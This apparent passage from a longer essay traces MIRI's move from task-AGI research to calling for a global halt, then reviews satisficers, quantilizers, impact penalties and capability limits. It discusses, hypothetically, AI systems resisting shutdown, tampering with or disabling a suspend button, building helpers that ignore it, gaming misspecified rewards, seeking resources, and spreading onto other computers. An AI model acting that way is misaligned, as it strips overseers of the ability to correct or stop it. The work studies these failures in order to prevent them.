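Researchers are still developing this approach, partly with money from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Formal verification can establish particular properties of AI-written code or of the software that contains an AI system. Some researchers are trying to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code, or to build systems from smaller, already verified parts. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave, and are neither common nor practical for such systems. For now, a developer could more plausibly get a certificate for a system that controls a reservoir's gates than for a general assistant asked to manage the reservoir.

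## The case for building no AGI yet, and why MIRI came to it

Every limited design depends on the developer being able to keep a very capable system within its limits, and nobody can yet show that a frontier system stays within them. MIRI has concluded that AGI should not be built until someone can show this. It reached this view only after its own attempt to find a safer way to build AGI had failed.

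### A research programme behind closed doors

In 2017, the year of its plan for a minimal aligned AGI, MIRI started several new lines of research. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained them in general terms in *2018 Update*. AI developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's settings little by little to improve its results. MIRI wanted an equally widely applicable alternative whose workings people could follow from the start.

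The alternative didn't have to be fast. Soares admitted that it would not recognise cats in photographs any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. MIRI could therefore use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician.

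Some staff hoped the research might eventually lead to a way to tackle the whole list of basic alignment problems. In a footnote, Soares explained that he meant the problems of getting an AGI to perform limited tasks, not everything needed for an autonomous AGI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes. So MIRI was still aiming for a task AGI in November 2018. One question he used to attract applicants was whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on the optimisation inside a system. An answer would help a great deal with the car-painting system, whose effort has no natural end.

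Soares called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, when he was ten, he could not make sense of infinity plus eight still being infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. He understood it by twenty because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts. He thought AI researchers, himself included, were still confused about what it means to "aim" a powerful system at a task.

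He worried that developers could reach AGI without ever clearing this up. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. It selected for genes that spread, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Likewise, developers who train a large system to achieve some goal can't assume that it will end up pursuing that goal.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. One reason was that an insight into safety might also help someone build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound instead of a single figure, but it doesn't make a computer any faster. Probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell beforehand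 which its results would resemble. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

He expected the policy to hurt MIRI considerably, since outsiders would give less feedback and donors would have less to judge. He also decided against focusing on outreach, because he thought most people worried about AGI were already doing it and MIRI was better at research. MIRI reversed its position on outreach just over five years later.

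### The admission of December 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was their approach, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because progress was slow. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a group making slow progress would do better to drop its project and look for one with a real chance.

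MIRI kept the work private, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. If the theory was sound and the researchers only ran short of time, someone could resume the work during a halt, but there would be little point if the theory was wrong.

The statement concerned only the research MIRI had begun in 2017, which some staff stayed on to try to rescue. Other work continued. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

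MIRI was still looking for a technical solution. Soares wanted new projects that might still lead to the first AGI systems having "alignable foundations". The possible strategies MIRI listed were all for research, such as housing a mix of approaches or committing to a single new one, and did not include campaigning for a halt. But MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most proposals from other groups, so they had no obvious approach to join.

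### From looking for a plan to asking for a halt

No convincing plan appeared, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he considered "the present gameboard to look incredibly grim" and could see no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for some miracle that his picture of the world had missed, and prepare to make use of it. In 2022 he published a mock strategy announcement about dying with dignity, which one critic later described as a resignation to death. MIRI's official position was less fatalistic. It held that it would be a mistake to give up, or to adopt cheerful assumptions because the realistic ones were unbearable.

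In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that this was because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

Events in 2023 had contributed to both changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a dangerous AGI with few or no further breakthroughs. That autumn, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52.

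Meanwhile, the public was taking the subject more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Even so, MIRI said its policy work was very unlikely to save the world, and that it was pursuing this work because every other plan it knew of was less likely to succeed.

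MIRI had stopped relying on a task AGI, but had not necessarily rejected the idea. Bourgon explained that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in aligned AI than in a treaty as a way to stop AGI from spreading. The 2017 plan was to use a task AGI to do this. MIRI changed its approach because of time and politics, and neither reason implies that an open-ended goal would be better than a task for a first AGI. MIRI still said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

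Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the official reasons. They thought that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. Instead, they thought researchers should find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Uploading had been Arbital's most developed example of a pivotal act, but in that plan a task AGI would design the scanner. Under the new proposal, people would have to develop uploading without an AGI's help, while governments kept everyone else from building one.

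### Why a bounded AGI is no exception

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including science and war.

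Even an AGI meant to do only one job poses a problem, because the developer has to get that job into the system. The book helped to spread the description of modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". A developer can reward a network for painting one car and stopping, but the reward only selects for behaviour during training, as evolution selected for genes. The developer can't determine the finished network's goals by inspecting it, and MIRI compares these models to black boxes.

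The designers of a task AGI therefore don't have to specify everything people value, but they still need a reliable way to give the system the goal they choose. Yudkowsky had long acknowledged that this might be nearly all of the difficulty. Designers could instead keep the system too weak to be dangerous, but he doubts that such a system could do anything decisive.

MIRI also thinks that time is short. In *The Problem* (2025), it says it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Even two decades would leave little time, given that one research programme ran for three years and ended with its leaders unsure why it had failed.

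Finally, one careful project isn't enough, because a company that spent ten years learning to build a safe task AGI would still be in danger from a rival that built an unsafe one in two. MIRI's 2017 plan dealt with this by giving the careful project a large lead, but nobody has found a way to guarantee one. The danger from rivals is why MIRI now wants the halt to be worldwide.

In one of several further statements published in autumn 2026, MIRI addresses the suggestion that a company or government could simply shut down a rogue agent. MIRI expects agents to soon be self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control. If so, designers could no longer rely on an off switch to enforce a limit, only on the system's own aims.

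The claim that nobody can yet verify a trained system's goals is much easier to defend than the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. One critic of the book pointed out that an AI might prevail over people and still make a deal with them. Or it might care about nothing at all and work as a tool, which is close to what Bengio hopes to build. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, complained that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions about very different kinds of AI, even though today's most capable systems learn from human writing and pick up human values and ways of thinking from it.

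A MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. The employee argued that any system able to end wars or invent longevity treatments would have to be very capable in the real world, and that such a system is far easier to build without a concern for people than with one. On this view, neural networks make things worse, because their makers understand them less well than they would a hand-built program. The reply explains why Yudkowsky's conclusion didn't change, but it gives no estimate of how much a system learns to care about people from human writing. Readers who think it learns a fair amount will put the risk lower, but they might still favour a halt, since most people would not accept even a one in ten chance of extinction.

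### What MIRI wants governments to do

Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If they aren't willing yet, MIRI would settle for an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decide to. Much of this depends on tracking AI chips. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has studied whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that frontier developers use. It also plans to work out the next steps towards tamper-proof ways to verify what a chip is doing.

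The team also compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to overtake people. MIRI reports that a halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out terms for a halt. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities but preserve access to current, safe applications. A task AGI would presumably have to wait, because building one would require the kind of advances the agreement is meant to stop.

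MIRI says AI development should stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem, but it conceded in its 2024 strategy update that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. Soares preferred human enhancement partly because officials could more easily recognise success and would be taking a smaller risk if they were wrong.

### Staff and money

MIRI still does alignment research, though at the end of 2025 it described this as a small amount of in-house work. Its communications team then had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Interest in limited systems has continued at MIRI since the change of strategy, as shown by Max Harms's later proposal there to make corrigibility an AGI's only goal.

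MIRI's new strategy costs about as much as its old research did. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the most in 2020 and the least in 2022 (Vermeer, 2024, *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*). It spent roughly $7.1 million in 2025, and its central estimate for 2026 was $8 million.

Vermeer didn't know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for campaigning. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, had mixed results. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, added $1.6 million in matching money. The $3.4 million total was MIRI's best result ever but only 57 per cent of its $6 million target. More than half of the donors were new, though they gave 38 per cent of the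 money.

Early in 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, which should now cover about three years of work. MIRI can afford to hire and to try new projects, but two donors supplied nearly four-fifths of the $16.3 million, so the money is poor evidence of broad public support for a halt.

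### Could a halt happen?

Many people who share MIRI's fears doubt that governments would ever agree to stop. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, one commenter predicted that it would fail to gain political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research. Advocates of "resilience" would rather prepare society to contain a rogue AI and recover from a disaster. They argue that governments could start now, whereas a pause faces political obstacles and alignment remains unsolved. Resilience seems worth having anyway, but it would be of little use in the disaster MIRI predicts, because nobody would be left to recover.

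Events in 2026 have made a halt look somewhat less far-fetched. In June, Anthropic supported keeping open the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier development. MIRI noted that by the autumn, chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, and there had been a series of incidents with rogue AI. MIRI has also collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China as evidence that the country wants to engage on global AI governance.

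But a slowdown or a temporary pause falls well short of what MIRI wants. Companies would keep their chips, staff and plans, and could resume whenever they judged that safety research had caught up. Being willing to talk about governance also doesn't mean being willing to accept inspections. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the need for international cooperation and said that Congress had not seriously discussed the threat to humanity. MIRI had long preferred a technical solution because an agreement would be difficult to enforce.

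Others accept that a pause is possible but doubt that it would achieve much. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's strategy argued that uploading is many decades away, so a pause of ten years would only postpone the problem. Another worried that uploaded people would not be safe, because someone with superhuman abilities and millions of years of subjective time could destroy everyone else through a single careless experiment. These objections are stronger against a short pause than a long one, but a long pause is harder to negotiate and maintain.

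### Did MIRI stop too soon?

Some of the disagreement came from inside MIRI. In a note to the 2024 strategy update, a staff member supported a short-term push on policy but argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and work on problems that regulators would face, such as how to base safety standards on reliable measurements. They thought that influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus were more likely to help than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

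MIRI's leaders could reply that they had tried research for most of two decades and that it had not kept up. A current employee still thinks the research push that ended in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, but acknowledges that it produced essentially nothing. That was only one programme, though, and MIRI's work on the theory of agents had gone better. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one participant described AFFINE, a network for this field that had applied for funding on behalf of several former members. It received only relatively small grants, and the field still had no institutional home.

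The two strategies also depend on each other. MIRI wants a halt so that people have time to learn how to build AGI safely, but this requires researchers to work on the problem during that time. One commenter argued that if researchers start building up the field of uploading now, they will be ready to use a pause when it comes, which matters most if the pause is short. The same reasoning applies to alignment, where a ten-year halt won by treaty would be much less useful if the few people who understood the problem had taken other jobs in the meantime.

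Some of those people have come to a view close to MIRI's. One of them, the researcher who answered Wei Dai, spent years working towards a task AGI and would now prefer that nobody built an AGI at all.

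## Can a goal be made to run out?

Nobody has yet found a limit on optimisation that has no loopholes, a problem Soares was asking MIRI's applicants about in 2018. Researchers have proposed rules that accept a good enough plan, rules that choose partly at random, penalties for changing the world, and direct limits on a system's abilities. Some of these proposals come with proofs, but the proofs rely on assumptions that are hard to meet in a general system.

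### The cauldron

In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a transcript of a talk at Google, Soares uses an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares imagines that Mickey has written a program for the broom. The program assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, estimates the expected score of each action it has time to evaluate, and picks one with a high estimate.

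As with the pink car, the goal looks bounded but puts no limit on effort. Arbital adds a deadline of 1 pm and counts the cauldron as full at 90 per cent, but the broom still doesn't stop. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches 1, because the cauldron might have a slow leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Suppose the broom estimates its probability of success at 0.99 after the first filling, and each further round removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The probability rises to 0.999, then 0.9999, and so on. The gains shrink from 0.009 to 0.0009, but they are always positive, so a program scored only on this probability will use whatever resources it can reach.

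Mickey could penalise effort. With a penalty of 0.001 per round, the broom would do one more round after the first filling, because that gains 0.009, and then stop, because the next round gains only 0.0009. But the penalty has to cover all the effort. Otherwise, the broom could spend one round building a second broom whose work isn't penalised, and get unlimited help for a penalty of 0.001.

The program is also faulty because its score leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. Soares suggests −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone dies, perhaps +0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". A broom with the complete list would stop fetching water once the risk of a flood outweighed the tiny gain. Limits on effort are attractive because nobody can write the complete list.

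Being able to switch the broom off does not easily solve the problem either. The cauldron is less likely to be full if someone stops the broom halfway, so a maximiser has a reason to prevent that. Soares considers changing the score so that, once someone presses a suspend button, the system scores 1 for being inactive. The system then has a reason to control the button, and to get it pressed if suspension is easier than carrying water.

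Designers can remove that incentive by adding a correction θ to the suspended score so that the best expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The resulting system is mathematically equivalent to one that assigns zero probability to the button being pressed. It won't tamper with the button, but it will accept an update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. Soares wanted a system that lets operators switch its goal, has no incentive to influence the switch, and keeps the switch working. At the time of the talk, MIRI knew of no design that did all three.

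### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a threshold, such as a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron, so it doesn't need to keep looking for slightly better plans.

But the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the broom carries out. Flooding the workshop is acceptable, since it also fills the cauldron. A plan that fills the cauldron by noon and destroys the world after 1 pm is acceptable too, because the goal covers nothing after the deadline. If the broom takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its safety depends on the order in which it happens to search.

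A satisficer that can change its own program might replace itself with a maximiser, which would certainly meet the threshold. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that the rule permits a system to go on satisficing but also permits it to switch to another rule. The switch could be a small change, since in many places in a program, taking the top-ranked option is as easy to write as taking a random high-ranked one. A limit on effort doesn't rule out the switch either, since a sufficiently clever and lazy person might build an AGI to do a job because that was less work.

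Satisficers have one theoretical advantage when it comes to self-improvement. An agent that improves itself needs grounds for trusting a more capable successor whose exact actions it can't predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, reports that mathematical results providing such grounds exist only for limited decision rules, including satisficing. These results help an agent establish that its successor will meet the threshold, but they don't rule out the successor going far beyond it.

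### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a rule that improves on ordinary behaviour by a limited amount. It needs a trusted distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability. *D* might record how often a careful person would take each action. The quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected score.
2. Keep the best ones, going down the ranking until their probabilities under *D* add up to a chosen fraction *q*.
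3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under *D*.

With *q* = 1, the system imitates the trusted distribution *D*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of *D*. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that *D* allows.

The bound takes two lines to derive. To make the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1, the quantilizer divides them by *q*, and it may have to trim the action on the borderline. No action *a* therefore has a probability *P*(*a*) greater than *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

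expected cost = Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*.

Nobody has to know what the cost is. The designers may never have thought of flooding, and the bound still covers it.

Suppose careful people would cause a disaster with one action in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so with at most one action in 100,000, and would reach that limit only if every disastrous action ranked in the best tenth. If a disastrous action ranked first, a maximiser would take it every time, causing disasters a million times as often as careful people would.

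A one in 100,000 chance of disaster per action becomes substantial when a system acts often. Over 10,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the people the system learned from. With *q* = 0.01, the system's chance could be as high as 63 per cent.

A quantilizer that chooses each step separately gives weaker protection against disasters that take several steps. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and people take each of them a tenth of the time, they would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing step by step may take all ten actions with certainty. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution over those plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work,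 acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Later mathematical work extended the method to sequences of decisions and found a reasonably fast algorithm, but it assumes that the harms from different steps are independent.

#### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing is the best choice. He divides the designer's real score into an explicit part, which the system knows, and a hidden part, which it can learn only from demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, and the demonstrators lose at most *k* on it on average, a quantilizer's average real score is at least its average explicit score minus *k*/*q*. No rule that stays as close to the demonstrations has a better guarantee. Arbital explains the intuition with an opponent who may make some outcomes terrible,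 as long as the average harm from ordinary behaviour stays low. This opponent could easily target a single brilliant plan, so choosing at random among many good ones is safer.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be very good. Suppose one habit of the demonstrators secretly prevents a loss of 1,000,000, another causes a loss of the same size, and each appears once in a thousand actions. The two cancel out, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. If the explicit score ranks the harmful habit in the best tenth and the helpful one below it, the quantilizer drops the helpful habit and makes the harmful one ten times as common. Its average hidden loss is then 10,000 per action. Carey proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

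Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In the first, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being far to the right, so an ordinary reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the learner made it fall over. In the third, a pinball player could score forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which he counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from the better-scoring part of 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human games respectively.

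The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner in all three games. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better in the hopping game than a system that imitated all the recordings, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the results don't follow the theory closely. Part of the reason may be that Carey's networks had only samples from the trusted distribution and could only approximate the rule.

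#### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A designer could train a network to predict what a person would do. But a very accurate predictor might give nearly all the probability to one action, leaving almost no others to choose from. A poor predictor would supply plenty of variety, but much of it would be the network's mistakes rather than things a person might sensibly do. *Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of how to estimate the trusted distribution's average error and decide what risk to accept. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

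This matters most for jobs that people can't already do. If only one in a billion human plans for a brain scanner would work, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably. The bound then allows up to a billion times the ordinary risk, so it guarantees nothing about a disaster that ordinary plans cause once in a million attempts. Arbital makes the related point that a good long-run outcome may be so unlikely on present trends that a quantilizer would aim for less.

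A quantilizer resists turning into a maximiser better than a satisficer does. MIRI points out that if handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. But programmers run optimising software every day, so it might not be so unlikely under a distribution learned from them. *Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. The bound covers the decision to build a successor, but not what the successor does afterwards.

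A quantilizer's protection comes from the distribution it samples from, not from the randomness of its choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis of power-seeking, using a distribution in which every option is equally likely. If most options give the agent more power, a random choice among the best options will often do so too.

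Yudkowsky describes a simpler, related idea that he calls conservatism. A conservative system that had been shown twenty burritos would make another very much like them, by cooking rather than with nanotechnology. Its designers would not have to think of including a poisoned burrito as a counterexample. The method has no bound like Taylor's, and Christiano doubted that it needed separate work, because he thought a system that learns what is definitely a burrito can already use that knowledge to make one.

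### Penalising side effects

Quantilizers limit how far a system departs from ordinary actions, while impact measures limit how much its actions change the world. Yudkowsky hoped "big impact" would be much simpler to define than "bad impact". If so, a system could avoid big bad changes by avoiding all big changes, or by checking them with its user first.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the system the score

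*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is the ordinary goal, *R* measures impact and *μ* sets the weight of the penalty. They put a ceiling on *u* but not on *R*, so that no gain on the task can pay for an unlimited amount of damage.

One proposal has the system measure its impact against a world where nobody ever managed to turn it on. For example, the start signal could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system can then compare the probable future if the signal arrived with the probable future if the gas blocked it.

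Every action changes something, if only the positions of a few atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of values. A system that took over the world would disturb a great many of these measurements.

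Only predictable differences count. If the AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and that decides a very close election, the effect is enormous but doesn't count. Nobody could have foreseen it, and many other small things could have done the same.

Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measuring how useful it would be, for a wide range of goals, to know that the AI had been on, or how much evidence a later investigator would need to detect that it had ever existed. These are proposed definitions, and the paper does not prove that any of them would rule out great harm by a superintelligent system.

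Yudkowsky's list of possible loopholes shows how that might happen. A system could hold everything around it still. It could alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink car. Or it could cancel out its own success, for instance by curing a patient and then making sure the patient died on the expected date.

#### Setting the penalty

Designers could start with a very large *μ*, so that the system does nothing, and lower it until something useful happens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe setting in between. Suppose a careful plan achieves *u* = 0.9 with an impact of 9, mostly because the news that the AI did anything changes the world. A reckless plan achieves *u* = 1 with an impact of 10. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. If *μ* is above 0.1, both plans score below zero and the system does nothing. If *μ* is slightly below 0.1, the reckless plan scores highest,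 so no value of *μ* makes the careful plan the best choice.

They preferred to exempt the effects people want from the penalty. Designers can exempt the system's message, for example. The penalty then blocks the system's other ways of influencing the world but doesn't make the message safe, so the difficulties of an oracle return.

In a more careful version, the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and if the AI is off, a share is chosen at random instead. The penalty compares only worlds where the chosen share did best. A random choice would pick the best share one time in a thousand, so a world where the AI gives good advice has to resemble a world where the random choice happened to be right.

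A thought experiment for bigger jobs has two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other, and each has a goal that concerns only worlds where the other is off. In such a world the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has almost no impact. Because both are in fact on, the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can see that the other is running, because its goal no longer determines what it should do.

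The approach also relies on the AI's own estimate of *R*, so a change to its prediction code could change the penalty. A series of AIs might each have a low impact but a large combined impact, unless designers make each one indifferent to the others.

Christiano suggested a different remedy for side effects in a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid them. MONA similarly leaves the judgement to people, with an overseer for each step. Yudkowsky thought researchers should solve such problems themselves, to be sure they were solved.

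### Preserving the ability to do other things

Instead of listing billions of measurements, later researchers looked at what an agent can still achieve. Relative reachability penalises actions that put situations out of reach, as breaking a vase does. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. In a simple form, an agent in situation *s* that takes action *a* receives

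*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *R* is the reward for the task, not the impact penalty of the previous formula. The sum runs over *N* auxiliary goals, which may be random. *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it pursued that goal from then on. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In an example with one auxiliary goal and λ = 0.1, the broom could still earn 10 points on that goal if it waits. It could earn 9 after carrying a bucket carefully, but only 2 after flooding the workshop. The penalties are 0.1 and 0.8, so if each action earns a task reward of 1, the net rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. If the broom seized the city's pumps and could then earn 50, the penalty would be 4. Because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, it discourages the broom from gathering power.

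The comparison with doing nothing has caused a good deal of trouble. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause, such as rain. If it compares the world with one where it never acted, it may undo its own work. The formula above compares each action with doing nothing *now*, so inaction carries no penalty and the agent isn't penalised repeatedly for one action. But once the broom has left a tap running, doing nothing leads to a flood, so turning off the tap would count as an impact.

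Doing nothing is also a poor standard for a system that is already driving a car. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a related reference point in 2021, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as the expected performance of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. This is a more sensible standard for the car, but only if a competent human is available.

#### The SafeLife experiments

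AUP first worked in toy environments, where preserving the ability to pursue many random goals often preserved the ability to do what the designer intended. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test. It uses Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch each square of a grid on or off according to its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The paper called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and argued that AUP needed more research before it could cope with such large and changeable worlds.

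In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with large, randomly generated grids, using one randomly generated auxiliary goal instead of many. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of efficiency.

Surprisingly, a single random goal was enough, which shows that designers don't always have to list what the agent should leave alone. But the evidence comes from experiments in a grid game, and nobody has proved that preserving the ability to pursue random goals preserves what people value. The penalty also measures only the agent's own abilities. If the agent built a helper that it couldn't redirect to the auxiliary goals, the helper might gain a lot of power without much effect on the penalty.

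#### Work since 2020

Three years later, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the proposals and found that a formal definition of low impact remained elusive, especially one that developers could build into an AI system.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a version of the AUP penalty in an agent meant to consider others. It averages changes over several imagined goals but counts only the negative changes. This lets the agent improve things freely, but it also removes the penalty for gaining power, and that penalty is one of AUP's main attractions for an AGI.

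*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP in two ways. It accepts any scoring function in place of the *Q* values, and it adjusts the weight λ while the agent is running, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This improves on turning Armstrong and Levinstein's dial by hand. But limiting the rate of violations is more useful for small, repeated harms than for a disaster that only has to happen once, and the scoring function still has to detect the harm.

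An impact penalty can also fail because the system tries too hard to satisfy it. A maximiser would keep optimising *R* to the twentieth decimal place, which is how it would find a subtle flaw in the definition. Mild optimisation would reduce that pressure, but on its own it might accept a low-effort plan that happened to be catastrophic. Arbital therefore recommends combining the impact penalty and mild optimisation with a small goal that the system can clearly achieve. Each part covers some of the others' failures, but designers should still try to make each one safe alone.

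An impact measure would also help with stopping a job. Yudkowsky suggests defining a plan as "abortable" if the system can quickly turn it into a low-impact plan at any time. The cauldron's owner could then stop the helpers along with the broom, if someone had already found a safe measure of impact.

### Limiting the system's power

An AI that is too weak to cause damage doesn't need a special scoring rule to prevent it. Narrow software has this protection by default, but an AGI's particular skills grow out of general ones. Suppose we want an AGI that is excellent at plumbing but hopeless at breaking into computers. Both jobs involve working out how an unfamiliar system behaves and finding an input that produces the desired result, so a general learner that can do the first may well be able to do the second.

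Yudkowsky thinks people often propose limits based on a mistaken picture of how the system works. Many have suggested removing an AGI's "drive" or "emotion" to curb its ambition, but a program that ranks actions by expected score need not contain either. Designers would need to understand the system's internal processes well to know which abilities they can separate, and they don't understand large neural networks that well.

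The system would also tend to push against the limit. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, as MIRI argued in its technical research agenda, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. More memory helps the broom predict leaks, and money buys a spare pump. A system can seek these resources without wanting power, as long as its rule makes slightly better odds worth having. Yudkowsky accordingly treats mild optimisation as a very general kind of limit, since a system that ignores tiny improvements has less reason to gather the means to make them. He also thinks a task AGI should not want more resources than the job needs, and should ask its user before acquiring new resources or developing new technology, even when the job needs them.

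These rules have to apply throughout the system. The broom's main program might settle for a 0.95 chance of success while a separate process that manages its memory tries to free as much memory as possible. That process might discover that it can move data onto other people's computers, and then onto more and more of them. The system would then keep expanding even after the cauldron was full and the broom had stopped. Soares warns that if designers can't tell whether any process inside a system is a resourceful open-ended optimiser, the safety of the system's main goal may not matter.

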